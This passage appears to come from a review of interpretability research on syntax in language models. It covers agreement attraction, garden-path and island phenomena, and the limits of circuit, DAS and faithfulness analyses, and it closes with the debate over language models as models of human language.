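At first the models nearly always prefer "is", the more frequent form. They then begin to match the verb to the noun just before it, which helps when both nouns are plural and hurts when a singular subject has a plural distractor. Later they improve on all four conditions. With most other verbs, the models first prefer the plural form, because forms like "admire" are more common than "admires". When the tokenizer splits the singular form into two tokens, the same changes tend to come later.

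The same wrong answer can have different causes at different points in training. A model that predicts "is" after "The athletes near the bike" may be choosing the more frequent verb at step 100 and agreeing with the nearest noun at step 500. Both heuristics choose the same verb for both members of a pair, so both score zero on the pairwise accuracy measure that Yao and colleagues use. The measure therefore can't distinguish the two phases.

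Michaelov and Arnett connect the phases to earlier evidence that transformers first learn how common individual words are, then how likely one word is to follow another, and then longer patterns. They looked only at the models' predictions and describe the study as exploratory. Patching the distractor at successive checkpoints would test their account directly. If the account is right, the distractor's number should have little effect in the first phase, a large effect in the second and a smaller one later.

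### Agreement attraction in trained models

In psycholinguistics, agreement attraction is the influence of a distractor on the verb. People read "were" faster in "The key to the cabinets were rusty" than in "The key to the cabinet were rusty", although both are ungrammatical. In *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing*, von der Malsburg and Padó (2026) compared such reading times with surprisals from eleven transformers.

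When the distractor was in a prepositional phrase, the models resembled people. After a singular subject, a plural distractor made the wrong plural verb 2.4 bits less surprising, or about five times as likely. The wrong verb was normally about 7 bits more surprising than the right one, so on average the models still strongly preferred the right verb. Researchers can therefore study the competing signal on items that the model gets right, which far outnumber the items it fails.

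The results were much less consistent across models for relative clauses such as "The marines who the officer want to promote", where "marines" is the distractor. No model reproduced the full human pattern. In grammatical sentences with plural "officers", ten of the eleven models assigned "want" a higher probability when the distractor was singular. If the distractor's number were competing with the subject's, a singular distractor should have lowered that probability.

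The surprisal of a single verb also depends on how well its meaning fits the sentence, which could explain some of these results. The difference in surprisal between "want" and "wants" would isolate agreement better. Even so, the results are a reason not to assume that a competing signal found in prepositional phrases also causes errors in relative clauses.

Turk and Neu (2026), in *Quantifying the cross-linguistic effects of syncretism on agreement attraction*, consider why some distractors interfere with agreement more than others. In one theory of human sentence processing, a verb prompts a search of memory for a noun with matching features, such as "plural" and "subject form". The search may occasionally return a distractor that has only some of these features. In "The statue in the elf's gardens", "gardens" has a form that could be a subject, while the possessive "elves'" in "The statue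 in the elves' garden" doesn't.

In GPT-2, making "garden" plural lowered the surprisal of the wrong plural verb by 2.0, compared with 0.5 for making "elf's" plural. This fits the theory, but "gardens" is the noun directly before the verb, so a nearest-noun heuristic would give the same result. The German items are a better test because the two kinds of distractor occupy the same position and differ in their article. People make more errors when the article could also belong to a subject, but the model's surprisals fell by nearly the same amount in both cases (0.60 and 0.66). On this evidence, the distractor's position may affect these models more than its case form does.

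Turk and Neu also measure how widely attention spreads over the nouns, as a sign of competition between them. But they take attention from BERT models and surprisal from GPT-2 models, so the attention pattern can't explain the surprisals. Patching the distractor's contribution to a head would test for competition more directly.

### Garden-path sentences

A garden-path sentence leads readers towards one structure and then turns out to have another. Most people expect a comma after "After the politician signed the bill", with "the bill" as the object of "signed". But the sentence could continue "was …", which makes "the bill" the subject of a new clause. Both continuations are possible, so a model that prefers the comma and assigns a low probability to the other structure isn't making an error.

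Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, used SAEs to find which features push Pythia-70M towards each continuation. They studied this structure and a second, as in "The guitarist knew the song", where "the song" can be the object of "knew" or the subject of a new clause. The model preferred the object reading in the first structure and the subject reading in the second.

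Many features in the upper layers had a plausible grammatical role. One was active at possible ends of subordinate clauses, another on subjects of embedded clauses, and a third on objects and nouns in prepositional phrases. But most of the features in the circuits came from the lowest layers, and each responded to one particular word. A feature for "the" affected the choice of continuation, although "the" fits both readings equally well. Other influential features had no clear interpretation.

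Features for both readings were active at the same time, with average activations of 0.27 to 0.41, so the model seems to represent both structures and weight them differently. To test whether it uses these features, Hanna and Mueller switched off the object features at "bill", set the subject features to 2.0 and moved the end-of-clause signal to "signed". This reversed the model's preference, and the opposite change reversed it in the "knew" sentences. Changing the same number of random features had no such effect. The experiment shows that the features can control the choice, but because 2.0 is about five to seven times the average activation, it doesn't show how much they normally contribute.

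The circuits also leave much unexplained. Their faithfulness is 0.20 for the "knew" sentences and 3.48 for the "signed" sentences. The second figure means the circuit's preference is about three and a half times as strong as the full model's, so other components must normally weaken it. This is a good reason not to attribute the preference only to the easily interpreted features.

In one study, Gemma 2 2B answered questions about complete garden-path sentences, such as whether the boy fed the chicken in "The boy fed the chicken smiled". The correct answer is no, because someone fed the chicken to him. The model was right 83.3% of the time on the "knew" structure and 70.9% on the "signed" structure. Its circuits for answering shared almost no features with those for predicting the next word, with an intersection over union of 0% and 0.2%, respectively. Changing the subject and object features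 had little effect on its answers, and the most important features for answering mostly promoted "Yes" or "No" in general. A wrong answer about a sentence is therefore weak evidence that the model predicted the wrong structure while processing it.

### Islands, where a missing prediction is correct

A model can also be correct to assign a gap low probability. English speakers don't readily accept a full stop after "I know what she hates art and loves", because the joined verb phrase is an island and "what" can't normally be the object of "loves" alone. If researchers scored every sentence with "what" by the probability the model assigns to a gap, they would count a low probability here as an error, and an intervention that raised it would make the model worse at English.

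The restriction has exceptions. Most people accept "I know what she looked down and saw", which has a similar structure. Abigail Fergus and colleagues collected ratings of 46 such verb phrases from 442 people, with about 20 people judging each phrase on a scale from 1 to 7. Boguraev and Mahowald could adapt 33 of these phrases for language models. Most models preferred a gap after "what" for the four phrases that people found most acceptable, but models did so much less often for the four least acceptable. After "that", they correctly expected an object in both groups.

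The models' gap expectations correlate with the human ratings at 0.54 to 0.80, so they account for roughly 30% to 64% of the variation between phrases. The phrases that people accept and a model rejects, or the reverse, would be the real errors to trace.

Boguraev and Mahowald tested whether language models process islands with their ordinary filler–gap mechanism. They used DAS on simple pairs like "I saw what she got" and "I saw that she got" to find directions in the outputs of whole layers, attention heads and MLP neurons in GPT-2, Pythia-410M and Qwen2-0.5B. They then applied these directions to joined phrases such as "I saw what she went back and got". The directions had larger effects on phrases where the model predicted a gap more strongly. Boguraev and Mahowald conclude that the model uses its ordinary filler–gap mechanism for these phrases, and that islands block it to varying degrees.

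The transfer to acceptable phrases is good evidence for a shared mechanism, but the correlation is less informative about blocking. In a strong island, the model's next-word predictions are nearly the same after "what" as after "that", so exchanging information between the two sentences can change little. We would expect a small effect whatever prevented the model from predicting a gap.

The tests for agreement errors can narrow this down. "I know what she" begins both acceptable and unacceptable sentences, so a left-to-right model has the same activations at "what" in both, and a missing feature there can't explain the difference. Either the signal doesn't reach the last verb or something overrides it after it arrives, and "blocking" could mean either. If the filler–gap direction still separates "what" from "that" at the last verb of an island, a later component must be overriding the signal.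 If it doesn't, the signal has probably been lost before the verb, or the model now encodes it differently.

To find what controls the blocking, the researchers ran another experiment in which they trained DAS to make an unacceptable phrase behave like an acceptable one. They chose eight phrases of each kind, trained on six and tested on the other two, with different choices in each of five runs. Swaps along the learned directions worked on the held-out phrases. The remaining phrases also fell along these directions roughly in order of how strongly the model predicted a gap, although training had included only the extremes.

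Some effect appeared from the first verb onward, although it had been expected mainly at the second verb, where it becomes clear whether a gap is possible. In GPT-2 the effect was strong at nearly every later position, while in the other two models it stayed weak until the last position. A simple classifier using only context-free word vectors identified the acceptable phrases with 75% accuracy from the first verb and 100% from the whole first verb phrase, though there were only 16 phrases. The directions may therefore partly reflect word meaning, or whether the first verb takes an object.

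**Two kinds of "and".** To see what one of these directions represents, Boguraev and Mahowald ran GPT-2 on 100,000 eight-token passages from Project Gutenberg and measured where each fell along the direction at "and" in layer 6. Passages near the acceptable phrases included "crept up and stolen" and "look up and see". Those near the unacceptable phrases included "meat and bread" and "books and papers". Other words followed a similar pattern, with "to" expressing a purpose on the acceptable side and "or" and "nor" on the unacceptable side.

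From this they propose that the model represents "and" differently when it links parts of one event and when it lists things. In "looked down and saw", the first action leads to the second, much as in "looked down to see", whereas the two parts of "hates art and loves" are independent. Linguists have made similar distinctions before. John Ross, who described the island in 1967, thought that phrases like "went to the store and bought" came from an underlying "went to the store to buy". The new proposal differs by treating the distinction as a matter of degree and locating it in the meaning of "and".

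Boguraev and Mahowald describe this analysis as qualitative and noisy, and they can't rule out simpler explanations, such as whether the first verb takes an object. The examples suggest a related explanation, that the direction might just track the word before "and". GPT-2 has not yet received the next word when it processes "and", so its activation there can depend only on the text up to that point. In most of the published examples on the acceptable side, "and" follows a word like "up" or "down", while on the other side it usually follows a noun. Ross's example "went to the store and bought" would help to separate these explanations, because a noun comes before "and" but a gap is still possible after "bought". If the direction groups this phrase with "looked down and saw", the preceding noun can't be what matters.

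## What a localisation result does not establish

Even if their measurements are correct, these experiments do not establish that language models handle questions and clefts with a single filler–gap rule, much as linguists describe it. That conclusion requires four assumptions, any of which could be false: the model's scores reflect knowledge of grammar, an intervention's effect shows how the model computes its answer, the components that two constructions share do the same job in both, and what holds for the model holds for people.

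### From a score to grammatical knowledge

Researchers can tell a heuristic from a rule only with sentences where the two give different results. In English, for example, moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary verb turns "The dog is asleep" into "Is the dog asleep?" "The dog that can bark is asleep" separates the two, because moving the first auxiliary gives the ungrammatical "\*Can the dog that bark is asleep?"

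Futrell and Mahowald (2026) describe two studies in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* In 2018, McCoy and colleagues trained recurrent networks to turn statements into questions, and the networks learned a heuristic based on word order. Ahuja and colleagues later used the same training data with a more realistic objective, and their models learned the structural rule instead.

Another objection is that a model that really knows grammar should be able to say whether a sentence is grammatical. Lupyan points out in *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) that base models, which have only learned to predict text, seem unable to do this, even though their surprisals separate good sentences from bad ones. Futrell and Mahowald reply that judging sentences is a separate skill, which many people also lack when the examples are strange enough, and that a model may use an entirely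 different system for it. Hanna and Mueller's garden-path results fit this reply, since Gemma's circuits for answering questions shared almost no features with its circuits for predicting the next word. But the reply limits what a minimal-pair circuit can explain, because it may play no part when a user asks the model about grammar.

A high score in a test category can also reflect a narrower range of grammar than the category's name suggests. Graichen and colleagues note that BLiMP contains only contrasts that fit into minimal pairs and gives easy and hard cases equal weight. For example, several models match or beat people on its ellipsis category, but that category covers only certain kinds of noun-phrase ellipsis, where the errors may be easy to spot.

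### Several explanations for one network

Patching can show that a component affects the choice between "is" and "are". Researchers often go further and say which steps the model follows, but several accounts may fit the same evidence. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with networks small enough to search almost exhaustively.

The researchers' main example is a network that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each. They ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly.

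They then tried to work out what each circuit does by labelling its neurons with logical operations such as "and" and "or". This invented neuron shows why more than one label can fit:

| Inputs | Activation | True if above 0.5 | True if above 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | No | No |
| 0, 1 | 1 | Yes | No |
| 1, 0 | 1 | Yes | No |
| 1, 1 | 2 | Yes | Yes |

The neuron computes "or" with the lower cut-off but "and" with the higher one. Each choice restricts the labels available for later neurons, but many combinations remain. The 85 circuits had an average of 536 consistent interpretations each, and 45,543 in total.

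Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, as researchers do with DAS. They started with two algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that behave like each algorithm's intermediate steps when their activations are swapped between inputs. They found 159 ways to map an algorithm onto the network that passed this test perfectly, including some for each algorithm. Even a perfect score on an intervention test therefore didn't show which algorithm the network used.

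No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms.

These counts probably exaggerate the disagreement, because adding a harmless connection to a perfect circuit gives another perfect circuit. A language model also has less spare capacity than a network that only computes XOR. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell, though only up to four functions. But they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers alone of a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should explain why.

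An explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful. For someone who only wants to switch a verb from singular to plural, any circuit that does so reliably is good enough. But researchers studying grammar often want to know whether a model follows the subject or merely the first noun, so they need to determine which explanation is right. Choosing the smallest circuit isn't a safe way to decide, since the right explanation could easily have one more component than a wrong one.

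A better approach is to use sentences for which the rival explanations make different predictions. Yao and colleagues' sentences beginning "At the office, the guard" can test the first-noun explanation of agreement because their first noun is not the subject.

### Matching a network to any algorithm

DAS can exchange information only along straight directions. It could miss a feature that a model encodes in a more complicated way, so it may seem sensible to allow more flexible maps. If φ is any reversible function of an activation vector, the general form of the swap is

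h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(b), with some coordinates replaced by those of φ(s))

where b and s are the base and source vectors. In DAS, φ just rotates the vector. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without any such restriction, the method can match almost any network to any algorithm for the same task. Their theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
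- No layer loses information about the input.
- At every layer, some activation vector would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough room to place the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network performs the task correctly.

An agreement example illustrates the idea behind the proof. If no layer loses information, every possible opening that ends in "doctors" produces a different vector at that word. An unrestricted φ can therefore act as a lookup table. For "The guards near the doctors", it writes the subject's number into one coordinate. For a rival algorithm, it writes the number of the first noun instead. After the swap, φ⁻¹ looks up a vector that makes the model give the answer the algorithm requires. Both algorithms would fit perfectly because φ itself carries them out.

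Sutter and colleagues used flexible maps to match an algorithm for the John-and-Mary task to Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The match was perfect even in models with random weights, which can't do the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, the most flexible map gave an almost perfect match at every checkpoint, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000.

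One way to make the method more informative is to allow only linear maps. Their accuracy in the 410-million-parameter model roughly followed the model's own performance, as it should if the map reveals something the model has learned. However, linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, and Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify preferring them. DAS, which is linear, also had effects in an untrained Pythia-1B. If a model encodes a feature non-linearly, linear maps will also miss it.

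A second check is to require the map to work on sentences it was not trained on. The learned maps failed when the training and test sentences used different names. The theorem proves that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples and apply it to others.

The grammatical studies described so far use single directions or whole components, so the theorem doesn't directly undermine them. But it makes tests on new words and templates more important. In Kumon and Yanaka's study, DAS directions for filler–gap dependencies largely failed such tests. Running the same procedure on an untrained copy of the model is another useful check, because any success there can't come from learned grammar.

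### What a faithfulness score depends on

Researchers often support a proposed circuit with a faithfulness score, the share of the model's preference that remains when they ablate everything else. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested how much such scores depend on the details. They took the best-known circuit for the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2, which had an original score of 87%, and varied how they measured it:

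- **What they ablated.** Removing individual connections instead of whole heads gave much higher scores.
- **What they put in its place.** Activations from other sentences gave lower scores than averages.
- **Where they ablated.** Scores fell when they ignored the word positions specified by the circuit.

Some combinations scored above 100% and others below 0%. A different method might have led the researchers to reject the circuit they proposed or to include other components in it.

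The order of the arithmetic matters too. In this invented example, the gap is the log-probability difference between the right and wrong answers:

| Item | Full model's gap | Circuit's gap | Circuit as a share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 75% |
| 2 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 100% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 500% |

Dividing the average gaps gives 92%, while averaging the three percentages gives 225%. The third item dominates the 225% figure because the full model had almost no preference on it. On real prompts, Miller and colleagues found individual scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Yao and colleagues average before dividing, which avoids this problem but hides how much the circuit's performance varies between sentences.

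Two newer studies trace similar problems to small denominators. In an example from *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), a circuit's measured error rose from 0.267 with 31 connections to about 80 when the circuit grew. The likely reason is a tiny normalising value, and poor scores on single prompts usually don't mean that the circuit lacks an important connection. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) estimates how far apart two scores for the same circuit can be when only the test prompts differ. With 200 prompts, the median gap was 5.6 percentage points, but the gap reached about 122 points in a case where an empty circuit scored almost as well as the full model. Small differences between circuits, or between one circuit's scores on two constructions, therefore need error bars.

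We can't use better statistics to determine which ablation is right, because each one defines a different task. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer built from a known program, so they knew exactly how it worked. One connection carried only information about word position. It seemed necessary when they set it to zero, because that destroyed the position information, but it seemed irrelevant when they replaced its value with the one from another input, because the positions were the same and nothing changed.

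Agreement circuits have the same ambiguity. Patching between sentences that differ only in the subject's number can't show why the model expects a verb at all. Setting activations to zero could reveal some of the components that this patching misses, but it could also damage the model in unrelated ways. Miller and colleagues recommend choosing the ablation that fits the claim and reporting it precisely. Scores under several ablations and for individual sentences would show how much a conclusion depends on the choice of ablation.

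### From shared components to a shared function

Overlap can't show whether a shared head carries the same information in both constructions. Consider an invented head whose output has two coordinates, one for grammatical number and one for the presence of a filler:

| Opening | Number | Filler |
|---|---|---|
| The guard near the doctors | −1 | 0 |
| The guards near the doctors | 1 | 0 |
| I know that the man liked | 0 | 0 |
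| I know who the man liked | 0 | 1 |

Patching the whole head changes the verb in the agreement pair and the choice between "him" and a full stop in the filler–gap pair. But swapping only along the direction learned from agreement, (1, 0), has no effect on the filler–gap pair. The head needn't represent either rule, because other components could determine which noun is the subject and where a gap can occur.

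Head L7 H6 in Pythia-1B seems to serve both filler–gap dependencies and agreement. It may be a real example, but neither study compares what it carries in the two cases. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites another case, in which Franco and colleagues found that name-copying heads can carry entirely different signals when the prompt is reworded.

A head that serves both constructions could still be evidence of common grammatical processing if it finds the right earlier word in the same way in both. Researchers could test this by patching the head's attention pattern separately from the information it copies. The transfer test by Boguraev and colleagues also helps, because their filler–gap directions had much less effect on agreement and so must carry something more specific than "information from an earlier word".

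Even successful transfer doesn't show that two constructions share a whole rule. Questions and clefts could share a signal that a filler still needs a gap, while different components determine where each construction allows one. Testing this requires sentences of both types that include positions where a gap is forbidden, such as inside an island.

Inferring different functions from different components is just as unsafe. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a single copying task, in which the model sees a sequence like "A B C D … A B C" and has to predict "D". The words came from four frequency ranges, with a mixed set as a control. Circuits for rare words were larger and contained different connections. Yet connections found for only one range generally helped with the others too, and a core common to most ranges recovered at least 99% of the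 circuits' performance in every model except the smallest.

In the agreement experiment with common and rare nouns, the shared core likewise recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. This is probably because the model has redundant routes and the search method keeps whichever ones happen to score slightly better on the sample. To check their tests, the researchers also trained small transformers to follow two different rules, and the tests detected the difference.

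The study didn't look for features inside a component, and the smallest difference it could reliably detect was about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. It also found that the usual way of testing a circuit can hide the problem. Many researchers keep all of a selected component's outgoing connections, even those the search removed. In the study, this raised accuracy by up to 85 points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

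Overlap counts are best used to choose which pairs of constructions to test functionally. Hanna and colleagues' grammatical circuits overlap little and transfer poorly between tasks. The poor transfer is better evidence of separate processing than the low overlap, although a circuit can also fail on a new task because it lacks a few components specific to that task.

### Which languages, models and constructions the evidence covers

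Graichen and colleagues' review shows that the wider literature is narrow in scope. The review covers 3,074 results from 337 articles published up to July 2025, so it omits the newest circuit studies.

| | Share |
|---|---|
| Articles that test only English | 69% |
| Articles that include English | 91% |
| Results from BERT | 30% |
| Results from BERT and its variants | 58% |
| Articles on bidirectional models only | 59% |
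| Articles on left-to-right models only | 28% |
| Articles that compare the two types | 13% |

Most of the circuit studies described above use left-to-right models such as Pythia and GPT-2. BERT also uses the words after a verb, so the large literature on BERT gives these studies less support than its size suggests.

Researchers have mostly studied parts of speech, dependency structure, agreement, hierarchical structure and word order. They have much less often studied negation, binding, ellipsis and filler–gap dependencies, which depend more on meaning. Some of the most detailed transfer experiments now cover filler–gap dependencies, but they come from only a few groups, and Boguraev co-authored three of the main studies.

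English is also likely to be a favourable case. In the review's statistical model, which covers 113 languages, accuracy is about 7 percentage points higher for each step up a scale of digital support. Only 42 of the 337 articles used an established benchmark (29 used BLiMP and 3 used SyntaxGym), so the results of the rest are hard to compare. Of the 140 articles that study internal mechanisms, 79% report clear evidence of syntactic knowledge. This figure relies on the articles' own conclusions, and studies that find nothing are less likely to be published.

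The models studied are also small. Li and Kim fitted probes to a model with 14 billion parameters, but few of the other studies described above go beyond 8 billion. The most detailed agreement circuit comes from Pythia-1B, and GPT-3 has 72 times as many attention heads. A larger model might use the same few steps or have many more redundant routes. The shared filler–gap heads in larger Pythia models are encouraging but weak evidence about models hundreds of times the size.

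### From models to human grammar

The last step is the most controversial. In *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (2026), Futrell and Mahowald argue that language models can serve as model systems for studying language but cannot replace linguistic theories. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article with 25 commentaries, and Futrell and Mahowald responded in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*.

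In *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025), Bolhuis and colleagues call the models "useless for linguistics" because they are probabilistic, need vast amounts of data and analyse only strings of words. Futrell and Mahowald reply that a system that learns from strings can represent more than strings, just as children who learn from sounds can represent more than sounds. The localisation results support this reply, because a number signal that still controls the verb across relative clauses and longer distractors is more than a record of which words often occur together. But the results show only what a model can represent, and people may do something quite different.

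Resnik (2026), in *Are Language Models Models?*, raises a more serious objection, based on David Marr's three levels for explaining an information-processing system: what it computes, which representations and steps it uses, and how its hardware carries them out. In Resnik's view, treating language models as models of human language is clearly wrong for the hardware, poorly motivated for the representations and steps, and problematic even for what they compute. Resnik asks readers to imagine aliens who learned to produce language by reading everything ever written, and sees no reason to expect their brains to work like ours. Similarly, sharks and dolphins both catch prey, but sharks sense electric fields while dolphins use echolocation.

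Futrell and Mahowald answer that dolphin scientists would learn a great deal from sharks whose brains they could easily examine. They would have to ask which parts of their own mechanism are necessary for catching prey. Futrell and Mahowald also expect more convergence than Resnik does, partly because neural networks for vision resemble the visual system in striking ways.

The shark reply is a good defence of studying language models, but accepting it means giving up the direct inference from models to people. A filler–gap direction in Pythia would suggest a hypothesis about the human mechanism, but the evidence for that hypothesis would have to come from people. The comparison with vision is also weaker than it looks. According to *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026), vision researchers already knew a sequence of processing stages in the brain that they could compare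 with a network's layers. Nobody knows the corresponding stages for language well enough to say what would count as a successful match.

The two sides also disagree on what a circuit could show about linguistic theory. Futrell and Mahowald borrow the idea of "real patterns" from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. People believe that the moon isn't made of cheese without ever having thought about it. There may be nothing in their heads that consistently corresponds to this belief, but it still helps to predict what they will say. Grammatical rules could be real in the same sense without matching any single circuit in a brain or a network. Millière (2026) is sympathetic to this view but, by Futrell and Mahowald's account, thinks they underestimate how precisely interpretability research could identify the algorithms that models use. They are less confident that the answers will be clean, and warn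 that researchers using an overly flexible method can find structure that isn't there.

If Futrell and Mahowald are right about real patterns, failing to find a circuit for a grammatical rule doesn't refute the rule. This reduces what localisation experiments can contribute to linguistic theory, but a positive result could still matter. Futrell and Mahowald say it would be a striking victory for generative linguistics, the tradition that describes grammar with formal rules and structures, if a learner with few built-in assumptions used the representations that generative linguists propose. So far, they think the success of language models favours theories that explain grammar through patterns of use. The shared filler–gap directions don't decide between these views, since both allow related constructions to have something in common.

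The findings may bear more directly on learning. In an earlier chapter, Millière argues that researchers could test claims about what children need to know in advance by using causal interventions on models trained under realistic conditions. Desai and Nair's experiment, which used a child-sized amount of training text, is a small example. If their result holds once the missing controls are run, it would show that a shared filler–gap representation can emerge without a built-in rule, but not that children acquire it this way. Several commentators stress that models and children learn very differently.

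To test whether a finding about a model also holds for people, researchers can derive a prediction from the model's mechanism and try it on human readers, as Lakretz and colleagues did with nested Italian sentences. Boguraev and Mahowald's proposal about two kinds of "and" would be a good one to test next. They could use the direction they found in GPT-2 to choose new verb phrases, predict which ones allow a gap, and ask English speakers to rate them.
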